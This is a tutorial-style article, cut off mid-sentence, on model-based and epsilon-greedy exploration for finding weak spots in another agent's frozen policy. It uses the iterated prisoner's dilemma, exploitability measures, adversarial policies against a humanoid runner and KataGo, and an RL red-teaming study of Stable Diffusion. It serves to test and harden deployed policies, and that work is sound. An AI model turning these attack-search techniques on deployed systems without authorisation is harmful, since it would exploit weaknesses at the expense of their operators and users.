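# Model-based exploration in deep reinforcement learning: finding the weak spots of another agent's policy

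## Policies, other agents and weak spots

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent often shares its environment with other agents, such as an opponent in Go, a partner in a negotiation, or other drivers on the road. An agent that does well in ordinary play can still have weak spots, and the people who deploy it have good reason to find them before someone else does. One way to find them is to train another agent solely for that purpose.

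The target agent is the agent under test, and the searching agent is the one that probes it. At first the searching agent can't predict what the target will do, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. One way to explore is to take some actions at random. The usual method, epsilon-greedy exploration, does this a set fraction of the time. Another way is model-based exploration, in which the searching agent learns a model of the target's behaviour and uses it to choose what to try next.

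### The basic terms, in a small game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, yet both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

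When the game is repeated, players can react to each other's past moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the repeated game famous with two computer tournaments around 1980. His payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*), so the temptation to defect was a little larger. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both tournaments. The target agent in the running example plays Tit for Two Tats, a more forgiving relative that defects only when the opponent has defected twice in a row (Stanford, *Axelrod's Tournament*).

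A state is a description of the current situation, ideally one that includes everything that bears on what happens next. Here the state is just the number of times in a row that the searching agent has defected. An action is a choice the agent can make in a state, and a reward is the number it receives afterwards. The whole game fits in a small table:

| Searching agent's current run of defections | Target's next move | If the searching agent cooperates | If the searching agent defects |
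|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate | Earns 3; run stays at none | Earns 4; run becomes one |
| One | Cooperate | Earns 3; run returns to none | Earns 4; run becomes two |
| Two or more | Defect | Earns 0; run returns to none | Earns 1; run stays at two or more |

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action an agent takes or the probability of each action. The policy "always cooperate" earns 3 a round against the target. The target's weak spot is that it never responds to a single defection, so alternating between defecting and cooperating earns 4 and 3 in turn, an average of 3.5 a round. No other policy does better over the long run. Repeating two defections followed by one cooperation averages about 2.67, and constant defection soon earns only 1 a round.

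To compare policies, an agent needs to add up rewards over time. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the discount as a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction ends at the next step. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards.

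With $\gamma = 0.9$, and assuming the best possible play after the first action, the Q-values in the first row of the table are 34.7 for cooperating and 35.3 for defecting. After one defection, they are 34.7 for cooperating and 32.6 for defecting again. An agent that always picks the action with the higher Q-value therefore alternates between defecting and cooperating. Steady cooperation is worth only 30. By contrast, an agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next reward, so it defects every time and ends up with 1 a round.

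An agent that doesn't know the table can learn the Q-values from experience. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, starts with a guess for every state and action and corrects the guess after each step. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, bases the correction on an error:

$$\text{error} = \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big) - Q(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ stands for the state that comes next. The error is the difference between what the agent has just experienced (the reward plus the best it now expects) and what it expected before. The agent adds $\alpha$ times this error to its old guess, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The method provably converges to the right Q-values, but among its conditions is that the agent visits every state and action infinitely often. An agent that never defects never learns what defection is worth.

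The running example has only six Q-values, but Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points, far too many for a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks, which may represent the Q-values, the policy or a model of the world. A deep Q-network, for instance, takes a state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action, and training shrinks the error defined above over batches of stored experience. The network generalises, so it produces an output even for states that never came up in training, but that output isn't guaranteed to be good. This applies to both the target's network and the searching agent's, and it is one reason to expect weak spots in deep policies.

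### Models of the environment and models of the agent

Q-learning is model-free. It uses experience to estimate future reward, without recording why an action leads to reward. Model-based methods learn to predict what happens next and use those predictions to choose actions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction between model-free methods, which distil future rewards into a value function or a policy, and one-step model-based methods, which predict the next state from the current one.

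Predicting what happens next when another agent is involved takes two models. An environment model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and everyone's actions, and an agent model predicts what the other agent will do. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define an agent model broadly, as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, goal or class of behaviour. As a use beyond choosing one's own moves, they mention tutoring systems that could model a human chess player to point out weaknesses in that person's play.

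Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' learner models the rules and the opponent together by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. Modelling them separately helps when the rules are already known, as they are in most games, because only the opponent is left to learn. A separate model of the opponent also stays correct when the payoffs change. Tit for Two Tats behaves the same under Axelrod's payoffs as before, so a searching agent with a correct model of it can work out, without playing another round, that alternating between defection and cooperation now earns an average of 4 per round.

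### A fixed target as part of the environment

The standard model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A two-player game is not a Markov decision process for either player, because the next state also depends on the other player's action.

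Holding the target's policy fixed removes the difficulty. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, spell out the step. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to $s'$ when the searching agent plays $a$ and the target plays $b$, and let $\pi(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the target plays $b$ in state $s$. Averaging over the target's possible moves gives

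$$T_\pi(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

and the target's action has dropped out. The same averaging works for the rewards. What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process with the target folded into it, and any single-agent learning method applies. The table above is one of these.

Gleave and colleagues add that even when the searching agent knows the rules $T$ perfectly, it does not know $T_\pi$, because it does not know the target's policy $\pi$. In that case it lacks only knowledge of the target, so an agent model is the natural thing to learn.

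The reduction works only if the target's policy stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. A target that learns or switches policy during play requires other methods.

The state also has to contain whatever the target responds to. If the searching agent records only its own last move, Tit for Two Tats looks erratic, because it retaliates against some defections and not others. The behaviour becomes perfectly regular once the agent records its last two moves. Among the basic assumptions of agent modelling, Albrecht and Stone list whether the factors behind the other agent's decisions are known in advance. They warn that predictions can become very unreliable when these factors are neither known nor recoverable from the history.

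### Best response and exploitability

A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given fixed policy. It is the optimal policy in the process just described. Against Tit for Two Tats, the best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating.

Exploitability measures how much a best response gains. The cleanest case is a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value $v^*$, the expected payoff that optimal play guarantees. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the shortfall

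$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

where $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is what the policy $\pi$ earns against its best response. (Exploitability proper averages the shortfall over the two players.) Take rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a target that plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. The value of the game is 0. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the target's shortfall is 0.25 a round.

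The prisoner's dilemma isn't zero-sum and has no single value of this kind, so the example needs a baseline. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for learning in games, defines a player's incentive to deviate as what its best response earns minus what its current policy earns. Starting from steady cooperation, that is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 a round. The target loses more, an average of 1.5 a round, because its reward now alternates between 0 and 3 instead of staying at 3.

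In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly by listing every situation a player can face and computing the best reply with dynamic programming. In larger games, the usual fallback is to train a new agent against the frozen policy and measure how much it wins. *NashPG* (2025) describes both methods. The fallback gives only a lower bound on how much can be won against the policy, because a better searcher might have won more. Timbers and colleagues measured how far short the fallback fell in games where the exact answer was available. Their neural-network searcher found 86% of the possible gain against a random player in Leduc poker, a tiny poker variant, but only 69% against a player that always calls in two-player Texas hold'em.

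In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on Solly, an agent they built for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They trained deep Q-networks against frozen copies of Solly from different points in its training. In the three-player game, these networks won about 1.0 unit a round from an early copy and about 0.25 from later ones. A network with hidden layers four times as large won no more, which makes 0.25 more believable as an estimate of the most an opponent could win, though *Beyond Reasoning* still treats it as a lower bound.

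Even when it is exact, exploitability doesn't measure how hard a policy's weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one ingenious line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since each loses every game to its best response. They propose also measuring how much training a searcher needs before it wins, which may be more useful to anyone choosing an exploration method.

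### Where a policy can be weak

One kind of weak spot is a line of play that beats the target. Gleave and colleagues found an example in a simulated game where a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games. They then trained a new blocker against the same runner, keeping the runner's policy fixed, and it won 86% while lying contorted on the ground, never standing up. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the blocker had been winning because the sight of it made the runner's policy choose bad actions, not because it was physically in the way.

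The other kind of weak spot is a starting situation in which the target fails even without an opponent trained to exploit it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites opponents trained to beat the Go program KataGo, which win more than 97% of games against it, although amateurs beat those opponents easily. It contrasts them with MADRID, a method that trains no opponent and searches directly for game settings that the target handles badly.

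Tit for Two Tats also has a weak spot of this kind. If it plays a copy of itself and both start with a history of two defections, each keeps defecting in response to the other, and both earn 1 a round forever. If either player cooperated once unprompted, both would be earning 3 a round again within two more rounds, but the policy never does this.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) argues that policies trained in zero-sum games should be harder to exploit than policies that may have learned to cooperate, since cooperation can itself be exploited. Tit for Two Tats is cooperative, and a person worked out how to exploit it by hand decades ago. TESTER, David Gladstein's entry in Axelrod's second tournament, defects on the first move to test the opponent's response. According to Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, if the opponent ever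 defects, TESTER cooperates and then plays Tit for Tat; otherwise it alternates between cooperating and defecting. TESTER exploited Tit for Two Tats but finished only 46th, because it lost more by trying to exploit less forgiving players than it gained.

### What the searching agent can see

The search is easier with more access to the target. With the most access, the searcher can read the target's internal state, which is made up of its network's weights and its activations as it decides. For Tit for Two Tats, this would mean reading the rule itself.

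Querying the policy is a more limited form of access. The searching agent can specify any situation and get the target's action, or its action probabilities, without having to reach that situation in play. Timbers and colleagues give their searching agent this access, and the agent uses the target's policy to simulate games and to infer which hidden cards the target is likely to hold. In the running example, three queries, one for each row of the table, would reveal the target's whole policy.

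Often the searching agent can only observe the target's actions in actual games, including games it plays against the target. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) uses this setting, learning to imitate the target from recorded interactions and passing what it learns to the attacking policy. The literature labels this kind of access inconsistently. Gleave and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker that can play against a frozen policy without seeing its weights, while *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* calls much the same arrangement "grey-box".

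If the searching agent can only watch the target, what it learns depends on its own actions. If it cooperates for a thousand rounds, it sees a thousand cooperations in return, whether the target plays Tit for Tat, plays Tit for Two Tats or never retaliates. To tell these apart, it has to defect at least once and then twice in a row, which loses a lot of reward against some targets.

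## Epsilon-greedy exploration and what it misses

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value can get stuck repeating its first choice. Suppose a searching agent starts with all its Q-values at zero against Tit for Two Tats and breaks the tie by cooperating. It earns 3, which raises its estimate for cooperating above its estimate for defecting, so it cooperates from then on.

Epsilon-greedy exploration breaks the loop by chance. Before each move the agent draws a random number. With probability $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) it picks uniformly from all the available actions. Otherwise it takes the greedy action, meaning the one with the highest Q-value. The uniform pick can also land on the greedy action, so with $|A|$ actions to choose from, *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the probabilities as

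$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{|A|} & \text{if } a \text{ is the greedy action} \\[2mm] \dfrac{\varepsilon}{|A|} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With four actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025.

Definitions of the rule vary slightly. In the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the exploring agent picks a random *other* action, which makes the probabilities 0.9 for the best action and 0.033 for each of the others. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) calls this version zeta-greedy and notes that an agent with an epsilon of 1 plays uniformly at random, while one with a zeta of 1 never plays the move it thinks best. A third option, the Boltzmann policy, makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, so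 the agent tries an action that looks slightly worse far more often than one that looks terrible.

In Q-learning, the epsilon-greedy rule determines which actions the agent takes, and therefore which experience it collects, but does not change the update formula. That formula uses the highest Q-value in the next state, so the agent learns what play would be worth without the random moves, even while it keeps making them. The rule has the same role in a deep Q-network.

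Most implementations anneal epsilon, starting it high and lowering it as the Q-values improve. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) lowers it from 1 to 0.01 over a million frames in its Atari experiments and trains for 200 million, so only one action in a hundred is random for nearly all of training. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses an exponential schedule, $0.9999^t$, which falls to 0.05 at about $t = 30{,}000$.

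Practitioners anneal epsilon because random moves lower an agent's reward. An agent that has learned the best response to Tit for Two Tats but keeps epsilon at 0.1 averages 3.425 a round instead of 3.5, which is a small loss. But if beating another target takes a specific sequence of ten moves, with four choices at each step, an agent with the same epsilon completes the sequence in only 46% of episodes, even if it knows every move.

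### What the method has going for it

Epsilon-greedy exploration takes only one random draw per step. It uses no model, so it can't be misled by a wrong one, as more elaborate methods can. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that earns a bonus for observations it has rarely made. In one small environment, the agent would maximise its bonus by continuing to watch a display of random labels and skipping the inspection that would teach it something.

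Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, credit epsilon-greedy's popularity to two further properties. Its exploration doesn't depend on learning progress, so bad exploration can't produce a bad policy that then explores even worse. It also gives every sequence of actions a nonzero probability. Q-learning's convergence guarantee relies on this coverage, which also gives the agent some chance of noticing that a target has switched strategy. Reducing epsilon to zero too early removes this coverage.

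In *CoupVisor*, a study of the bluffing card game Coup, Huynh (2026) writes that acting unpredictably can improve an agent's estimates and keep opponents from reading it. Only the first reason applies when searching for a frozen target's weak spots, because the target isn't trying to read its opponent.

### The odds of finding a ten-move line

Some weak spots work like a combination lock. Suppose the target plays well except against one sequence of ten actions, with four actions available at each step and no reward until the end. An agent that plays uniformly at random gets the sequence right with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, or about once in 1.05 million episodes.

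For an epsilon-greedy agent, the odds depend on how much of the sequence it would have played anyway. If $d$ of the ten steps depart from the greedy action, the chance per episode is

$$0.025^{\,d} \times 0.925^{\,10-d}$$

at an epsilon of 0.1. This assumes that the greedy actions don't change before the first success, which is reasonable when nothing along the way earns a reward.

| Steps that depart from the greedy action | Chance per episode | Average wait |
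|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 81 episodes |
| 2 | 0.00033 | 3,000 episodes |
| 3 | 0.0000091 | 110,000 episodes |
| 4 | 0.00000024 | 4.1 million episodes |
| 10 | about $10^{-16}$ | about $10^{16}$ episodes |

Each extra departure from the greedy action makes the wait 37 times longer. With four or more departures, the agent would do better to ignore its Q-values and choose actions at random.

The weakness of Tit for Two Tats is relatively easy for epsilon-greedy exploration to find, because a single defection during steady cooperation immediately increases the agent's reward. With two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the first defection comes after 20 rounds on average.

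Tuning epsilon helps, but not enough. For three departures, the best value is 0.4, which reduces the wait from 110,000 episodes to about 12,000. For ten departures, the best value is 1, which is random play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports this problem in practice. Its deep Q-network had stagnated while learning to set a parameter of a search algorithm, and raising epsilon in steps from 0.2 to 0.5 barely changed the learning curves.

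### A learner that keeps records

Another learner might record what followed each action at each stage and always plan a route to an action it hasn't tried yet. The R-max algorithm is built on this idea. If the learner can see which stage it has reached, the target always responds in the same way, and a wrong action ends the episode, then the learner needs at most 31 episodes to succeed. Each of the ten stages has three wrong actions out of four, so at most 30 episodes can fail. The average is about 16 episodes.

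That is an enormous improvement on a million, and it depends on all three assumptions.

Suppose first that the learner can't see the stages. Every episode runs for ten steps and ends in a win or a loss, with no sign of where the learner went wrong. A loss then rules out only one of the 1.05 million sequences. Even if the learner never repeats a sequence, it needs about 524,000 episodes on average to win, half as many as random play.

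If the responses are partly random, the learner has to repeat its tests. If the right action works nine times in ten, it fails twice in a row only 1% of the time, so the learner can reasonably rule out an action after two failures, and the search takes perhaps twice as long. The later stages also become harder to reach. Even a learner that knows the right actions reaches the tenth stage in only 39% of episodes, and if each right action worked half the time, it would reach that stage in one episode out of 512.

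Finally, a wrong action may lead somewhere new instead of ending the episode. The length of the search then depends on the number of different situations. It stays short if wrong moves lead back to a few familiar ones. But if every sequence of moves leads to a different position, as nearly happens in Go, ten steps with four actions each have $4^{10}$ different endings, and a table of records is no help. The learner then needs a model that generalises, so that it can predict how the target will respond in positions it has never seen.

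### When random exploration is enough

Real tasks are rarely as bare as a combination lock, and epsilon-greedy agents have learned plenty of them. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, worked out conditions under which they provably do so in reasonable time. Take an agent whose current greedy policy is $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be some better policy. Dann and colleagues define the "myopic exploration gap" as the largest value, over all choices of $\pi'$, of

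$$\alpha = \frac{V(\pi') - V(\pi)}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where $V$ is the expected return and $c$ measures how badly the agent's exploration covers the situations that would reveal the difference. In a small game with a table of states, $c$ is the smallest number (at least 1) such that the exploring agent visits each state and action at least $1/c$ times as often as $\pi$ and $\pi'$ do. The number of episodes the agent spends on poor policies grows roughly as $1/\alpha^2$. Dann and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so a cleverer proof couldn't make the problem go away.

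In the worst case, for an episode of $H$ steps, $\alpha$ shrinks to $(\varepsilon/|A|)^{H/2}$ times the difference in value, so the number of episodes is on the order of $(|A|/\varepsilon)^H$. With four actions, an epsilon of 0.1 and ten steps, this is $40^{10}$, or about $10^{16}$, which matches the last row of the table above.

Under this definition, an agent can also avoid the worst case through a series of small improvements, because the policy $\pi'$ only has to be better than the current one, not optimal. Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent must walk 13 steps to a goal. If only the goal gives a reward, the exponent is 13. If there is also a small reward every $B$ steps along the path, the exponent falls to $B$, because the agent never has to get more than $B$ steps right by luck. But if the small rewards lead away from the goal, the agent learns to follow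 them into the wrong corner, and the exponent returns to 13.

Success in searching for weak spots therefore depends heavily on whether the reward reflects partial progress against the target. A searching agent whose reward rises a little with each correct move can work towards the weak spot step by step, but one that sees only wins and losses may have nothing to guide it. The third grid is the most worrying, because a target may have a small weakness that draws the search away from a large one.

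Random exploration may be unnecessary when the reward gives enough guidance. *NFQ2.0* (2025) set epsilon to zero on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a reward designed to guide learning. The results were no worse and learning was no slower. Success on a task like that is little evidence of how well a method explores.

The other easy case is a problem with only one step, where actions don't affect what comes next. The exponent then disappears, and $\alpha$ is at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon/|A|}$ times the difference in value. Searching for inputs that a system handles badly often has this form, and epsilon-greedy has recently done well at it. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) searched about 3,000 topics for the hardest ones for machine translation systems. Each trial drew a text on one topic, had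 the systems translate it and scored the errors. With probability 0.7 the search picked a topic it had never tried, and otherwise it returned to the topic with the worst average so far, up to a cap.

This search found ten topics nearly as hard as the true top ten, with 6% of the testing an exhaustive search would need. After 6,000 trials, its picks had an average difficulty of 23.98 on a 100-point scale, compared with 24.56 for the true top ten and 16.62 for random sampling. Xu and colleagues also tried predicting the difficulty of untested topics from topics with similar keywords, which is a very simple model of where the target fails. This did no better than epsilon-greedy search, and sometimes did worse. They suspect the reason is that similar topics weren't similarly hard.

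This version of the rule explores only untried topics, so it keeps a record of which topics have been tried, like the learner in the previous section. Standard epsilon-greedy exploration would waste some of its random picks on topics already tested.

### Longer sequences on benchmarks

DeepSea is a benchmark version of the combination lock. The agent makes $N$ choices between two actions, and only one sequence earns a positive reward. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, solved it for lengths up to 50, where there are about $10^{15}$ possible sequences. The number of episodes needed grew roughly as $N^{1.45}$, so doubling the length multiplied it by about 2.7, whereas under random play each extra step doubles it.

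Vashishtha's agent keeps a range of plausible Q-functions instead of a single estimate. It draws one at the start of each episode and acts on it until the end. If that Q-function assigns an optimistically high value to a distant, untested state, the agent keeps heading there, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent would take one random step and then turn back. An earlier method also tracked uncertainty, but only in the network's last layer, and it failed to solve DeepSea in the same experiments.

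Dabney and colleagues tried a simpler fix, which keeps the epsilon rule but has the agent repeat each random action for a random number of steps, usually few but occasionally very many. The probability of $n$ steps is proportional to $1/n^2$, so about 6% of these runs last ten steps or more. If the lock opens when the same action is taken ten times in a row, and that action is never the greedy one, an agent with four actions and an epsilon of 0.1 finds the sequence about once in 630 episodes, compared with about once in $10^{16}$ for standard epsilon-greedy exploration.

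Repeating an action doesn't help an agent find a sequence that mixes actions, and can make finding it harder. Dabney and colleagues name several environments where they expect their action-repeating variant to do worse than standard epsilon-greedy, including a maze with a turn every few steps and a version of DeepSea in which the effect of each action varies from state to state. A winning line in a board game is more like the maze. Repetition is more likely to help in a driving simulator, where holding the brake for two seconds is a reasonable thing to try.

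Researchers in the 2010s compared exploration methods mainly on Atari games. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) trained a model to predict what would happen next and rewarded the agent for reaching situations that the model predicted badly. On 14 games, this agent learned significantly faster than a deep Q-network with epsilon-greedy exploration. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gave a bonus for rarely seen screens and made quick progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game full of traps in which rewards are far apart. Both papers chose games on which earlier methods had done poorly, which favoured the new methods.

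Ali Taïga and colleagues then ran several bonus methods on a wider set of games, using the same stronger agent and amount of training for each. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, epsilon-greedy exploration did poorly, while the bonus methods reached 2,500 to 5,000 points. On five of the six other games considered hard to explore, the bonuses were no better than epsilon-greedy, and on easier games they often hurt performance. Much of the earlier progress had apparently come from better learning algorithms. Dabney and colleagues found the same pattern across 57 games. Their agent's median score was 2.26 times human level with epsilon-greedy, 1.73 with a count-based bonus and 2.30 with repeated actions.

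These results are several years old, and directed exploration has improved since. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports the best scores so far on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Venture* among methods that use no game-specific knowledge. Its search needed roughly a tenth as much play to explore as standard bonus methods did. The search runs many copies of the game at once, taking random actions in each for 3 to 20 steps. It then picks the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties in favour of the least familiar state, and restarts the failed copies from that copy's state.

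The actions in this search are still random, and the search directs only the choice of where to continue. This can be enough. In the lock example, random play would need 40 attempts on average, instead of a million episodes, if the agent could save the game after each correct move. However, the searcher must be able to restore a saved state, including the target's memory. A developer testing a policy in a simulator can usually do this, but someone playing against a deployed system can't.

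In *Delightful Exploration* (2026), the agent considers replacing its usual choice exactly as often as in epsilon-greedy exploration, but only with actions whose expected improvement exceeds a threshold. When no action qualifies, the agent keeps its usual choice, so it stops exploring once there is nothing useful left to try. Epsilon-greedy exploration has no such threshold and picks uniformly at random, so the expected improvement of its pick is the average over all actions, even when most offer little.

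None of this proves that the searcher needs a model of its environment or of its opponent. Vashishtha's agent is a variant of Q-learning, which is model-free. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) also presents a model-free agent, which tracks its uncertainty about long-term reward. It reached new states more effectively and earned higher returns than strong baselines, including model-based ones. An agent can beat epsilon-greedy exploration on long sequences by remembering what remains unknown and heading for it over many steps, and a learned model is one way to do that.

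### One weak spot or many

A searching agent can also exploit what it finds too heavily. In *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) trained agents to find prompts that the image generator Stable Diffusion handles badly. Each action filled the blanks in a prompt with a personal attribute, a profession and a place. A language model, GPT-4o, compared the image with the prompt and gave a higher reward for a worse match.

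One study compared a deep Q-network with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly and sample from them, so they can keep trying many different actions. The Q-network chose its most frequent combination 812 times, compared with 26 for PPO and 47 for A2C. The entropy of the choices, which is higher when an agent spreads them more evenly, was 1.67 for the Q-network, 5.95 for PPO and 5.60 for A2C.

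Sagar and colleagues attribute the Q-network's narrow focus to epsilon-greedy exploration. As epsilon falls, the agent takes the highest-valued action more often, and it may never discover other failures. They consider the Q-network good for finding a single failure quickly and suggest running it several times to find more. But the Q-network also did worse on total reward, which it was trained to maximize, collecting about 362,000 compared with 445,000 for PPO and 437,000 for A2C.

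The experiment compares whole algorithms on only one target, so it can't separate the effect of epsilon from other differences in how they learn. Still, the Q-network's behaviour fits its training objective. An agent that maximises reward has no reason to look for a second weak spot once it has a reliable first one. A developer who wants a list of failures to fix has to reward the search for finding new ones, or exclude each known failure before searching again.

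## Learning a model of the other agent

The searching agent watches its target play and records each situation along with the action the target took there. It can then learn to predict the action from the situation by ordinary supervised learning, which is called behaviour cloning when used to copy an agent in this way. The searching agent needs to know only what the target could observe and what the target did next, not the target's goals or how it works inside.

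An agent can't always observe another agent's actions directly. A robot footballer, for example, can see that the ball and the players have moved, but not which action another robot chose. Albrecht and Stone describe a system that trains one classifier to infer the last action from two consecutive states, then uses the inferred actions to train another to predict the next action.

### From observed moves to probabilities

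The usual agent model is a neural network that takes a situation $s$ and outputs a probability $\hat\pi(b \mid s)$ for each action $b$. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy over $N$ observed pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi(b_i \mid s_i)$$

where $b_i$ is the action the target took in situation $s_i$. A prediction costs nothing if the network gave the actual action a probability of 1, and the cost grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

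The rock-paper-scissors target from earlier plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. An untrained network that gives each move a probability of one third has a loss of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The network computes a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. When the target plays rock, the gradient update raises rock's score in proportion to 0.67 (the gap between 1 and the prediction) and lowers each of the other two in proportion to 0.33. One step of size 1 raises rock's probability from 0.33 to 0.58.

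Real training takes much smaller steps, so the predictions settle near 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, where the loss is 1.04. The loss can't fall further because the target's choices are partly random. A network that gave rock a probability of 0.9 and split the rest evenly would have a loss of 1.55, which is worse than the untrained network's, even though rock is the most likely move. Planning with that network would also go wrong, because its predictions imply that always playing paper earns 0.85 a round when the true figure is 0.25.

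### How much history the model needs

A model can only use the information in its input. Suppose the searching agent plays against Tit for Two Tats, defects at random with probability $p$ in each round, and trains a model whose only input is the agent's last move. The target retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a defection draws retaliation with probability $p$. The model's best estimate of that chance is therefore $p$, which depends on how often the searching agent defects and is not part of the target's rule.

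The table shows the average reward per round that each model implies for three ways of playing, using the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 from the running example.

| Model | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of memory, 5% defections in the data | 3 | 3.43 | 3.85 |
| One round of memory, 50% defections in the data | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Two rounds of memory | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

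The one-round model makes constant defection look best when the data contain few defections, and steady cooperation look best when they contain many. The switch comes at $p = 1/3$, where all three policies tie at 3 a round, so no rate of random defection makes this model favour alternating, the real best response, and more data wouldn't help. The model with two rounds of memory has only four histories to learn, predicts the target perfectly, and gives the true values in the last row. Whether a searching agent can find this weak spot by planning therefore depends on what its model can represent.

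A model that counts what the target did after each history needs a separate count for every history, so a longer memory requires many more counts. With two moves per round, there are 1,024 possible histories of the searching agent's own moves over ten rounds, and more than a million if the target's moves are included. Albrecht and Stone warn that too much history makes learning slow. One method they describe keeps counts for many subsets of the recent past and predicts from whichever subset gives the most certain answer. Another looks for the shortest memory whose predictions stay close to those of the longest. Against Tit for Two Tats, that would be two rounds.

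### Counts and libraries of known types

Counting the other agent's actions remains a sensible choice in small games. In the oldest version, fictitious play, which dates from 1951, the agent assumes that the other player will choose each action as often as it has so far. Later versions keep separate counts for separate situations. A searching agent can also start from a reasonable guess instead of an empty table. Albrecht and Stone cite a poker program that starts with the strategy of a rational player and shifts its predictions towards the opponent's observed frequencies as it plays more hands.

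If the searching agent already has a good idea of what the target might be, it can choose from a library of known types. It assigns each type a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the probability that this type would have made the observed move and then rescaling so that they sum to 1. Suppose the library holds Tit for Tat, Tit for Two Tats and a player that always cooperates, each with a probability of one third. The searching agent defects once and the target cooperates in the next round, which rules out Tit for Tat and leaves the others at one half each. If the searching agent also defects in that next round and the target then retaliates, only Tit for Two Tats remains, so two defections are enough to identify the target's whole policy.

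The method is fast because it assumes that the target's policy is in the library. If the target retaliated only after three defections in a row, the same test would leave the searching agent certain that it faced a player that always cooperates. The target's retaliation after the third defection would expose the mistake. But if the types in the library act partly at random, no single move rules them all out, and their probabilities still sum to 1 however badly they all fit. Albrecht and Stone list this as a basic limitation of the method.

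### Opponent models inside a Q-network

Counts, type libraries and cloned networks all predict the target's moves explicitly. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether an agent that only wants a high score needs such predictions. Their Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON) encodes the state of the game with one network and a few hand-chosen statistics about the opponent with another. In the simpler version, the agent joins the two encodings and computes its Q-values from the result. In the other version, a mixture of experts, several small networks each compute Q-values $Q_i$ from the state, and the opponent's encoding sets the weights in the average

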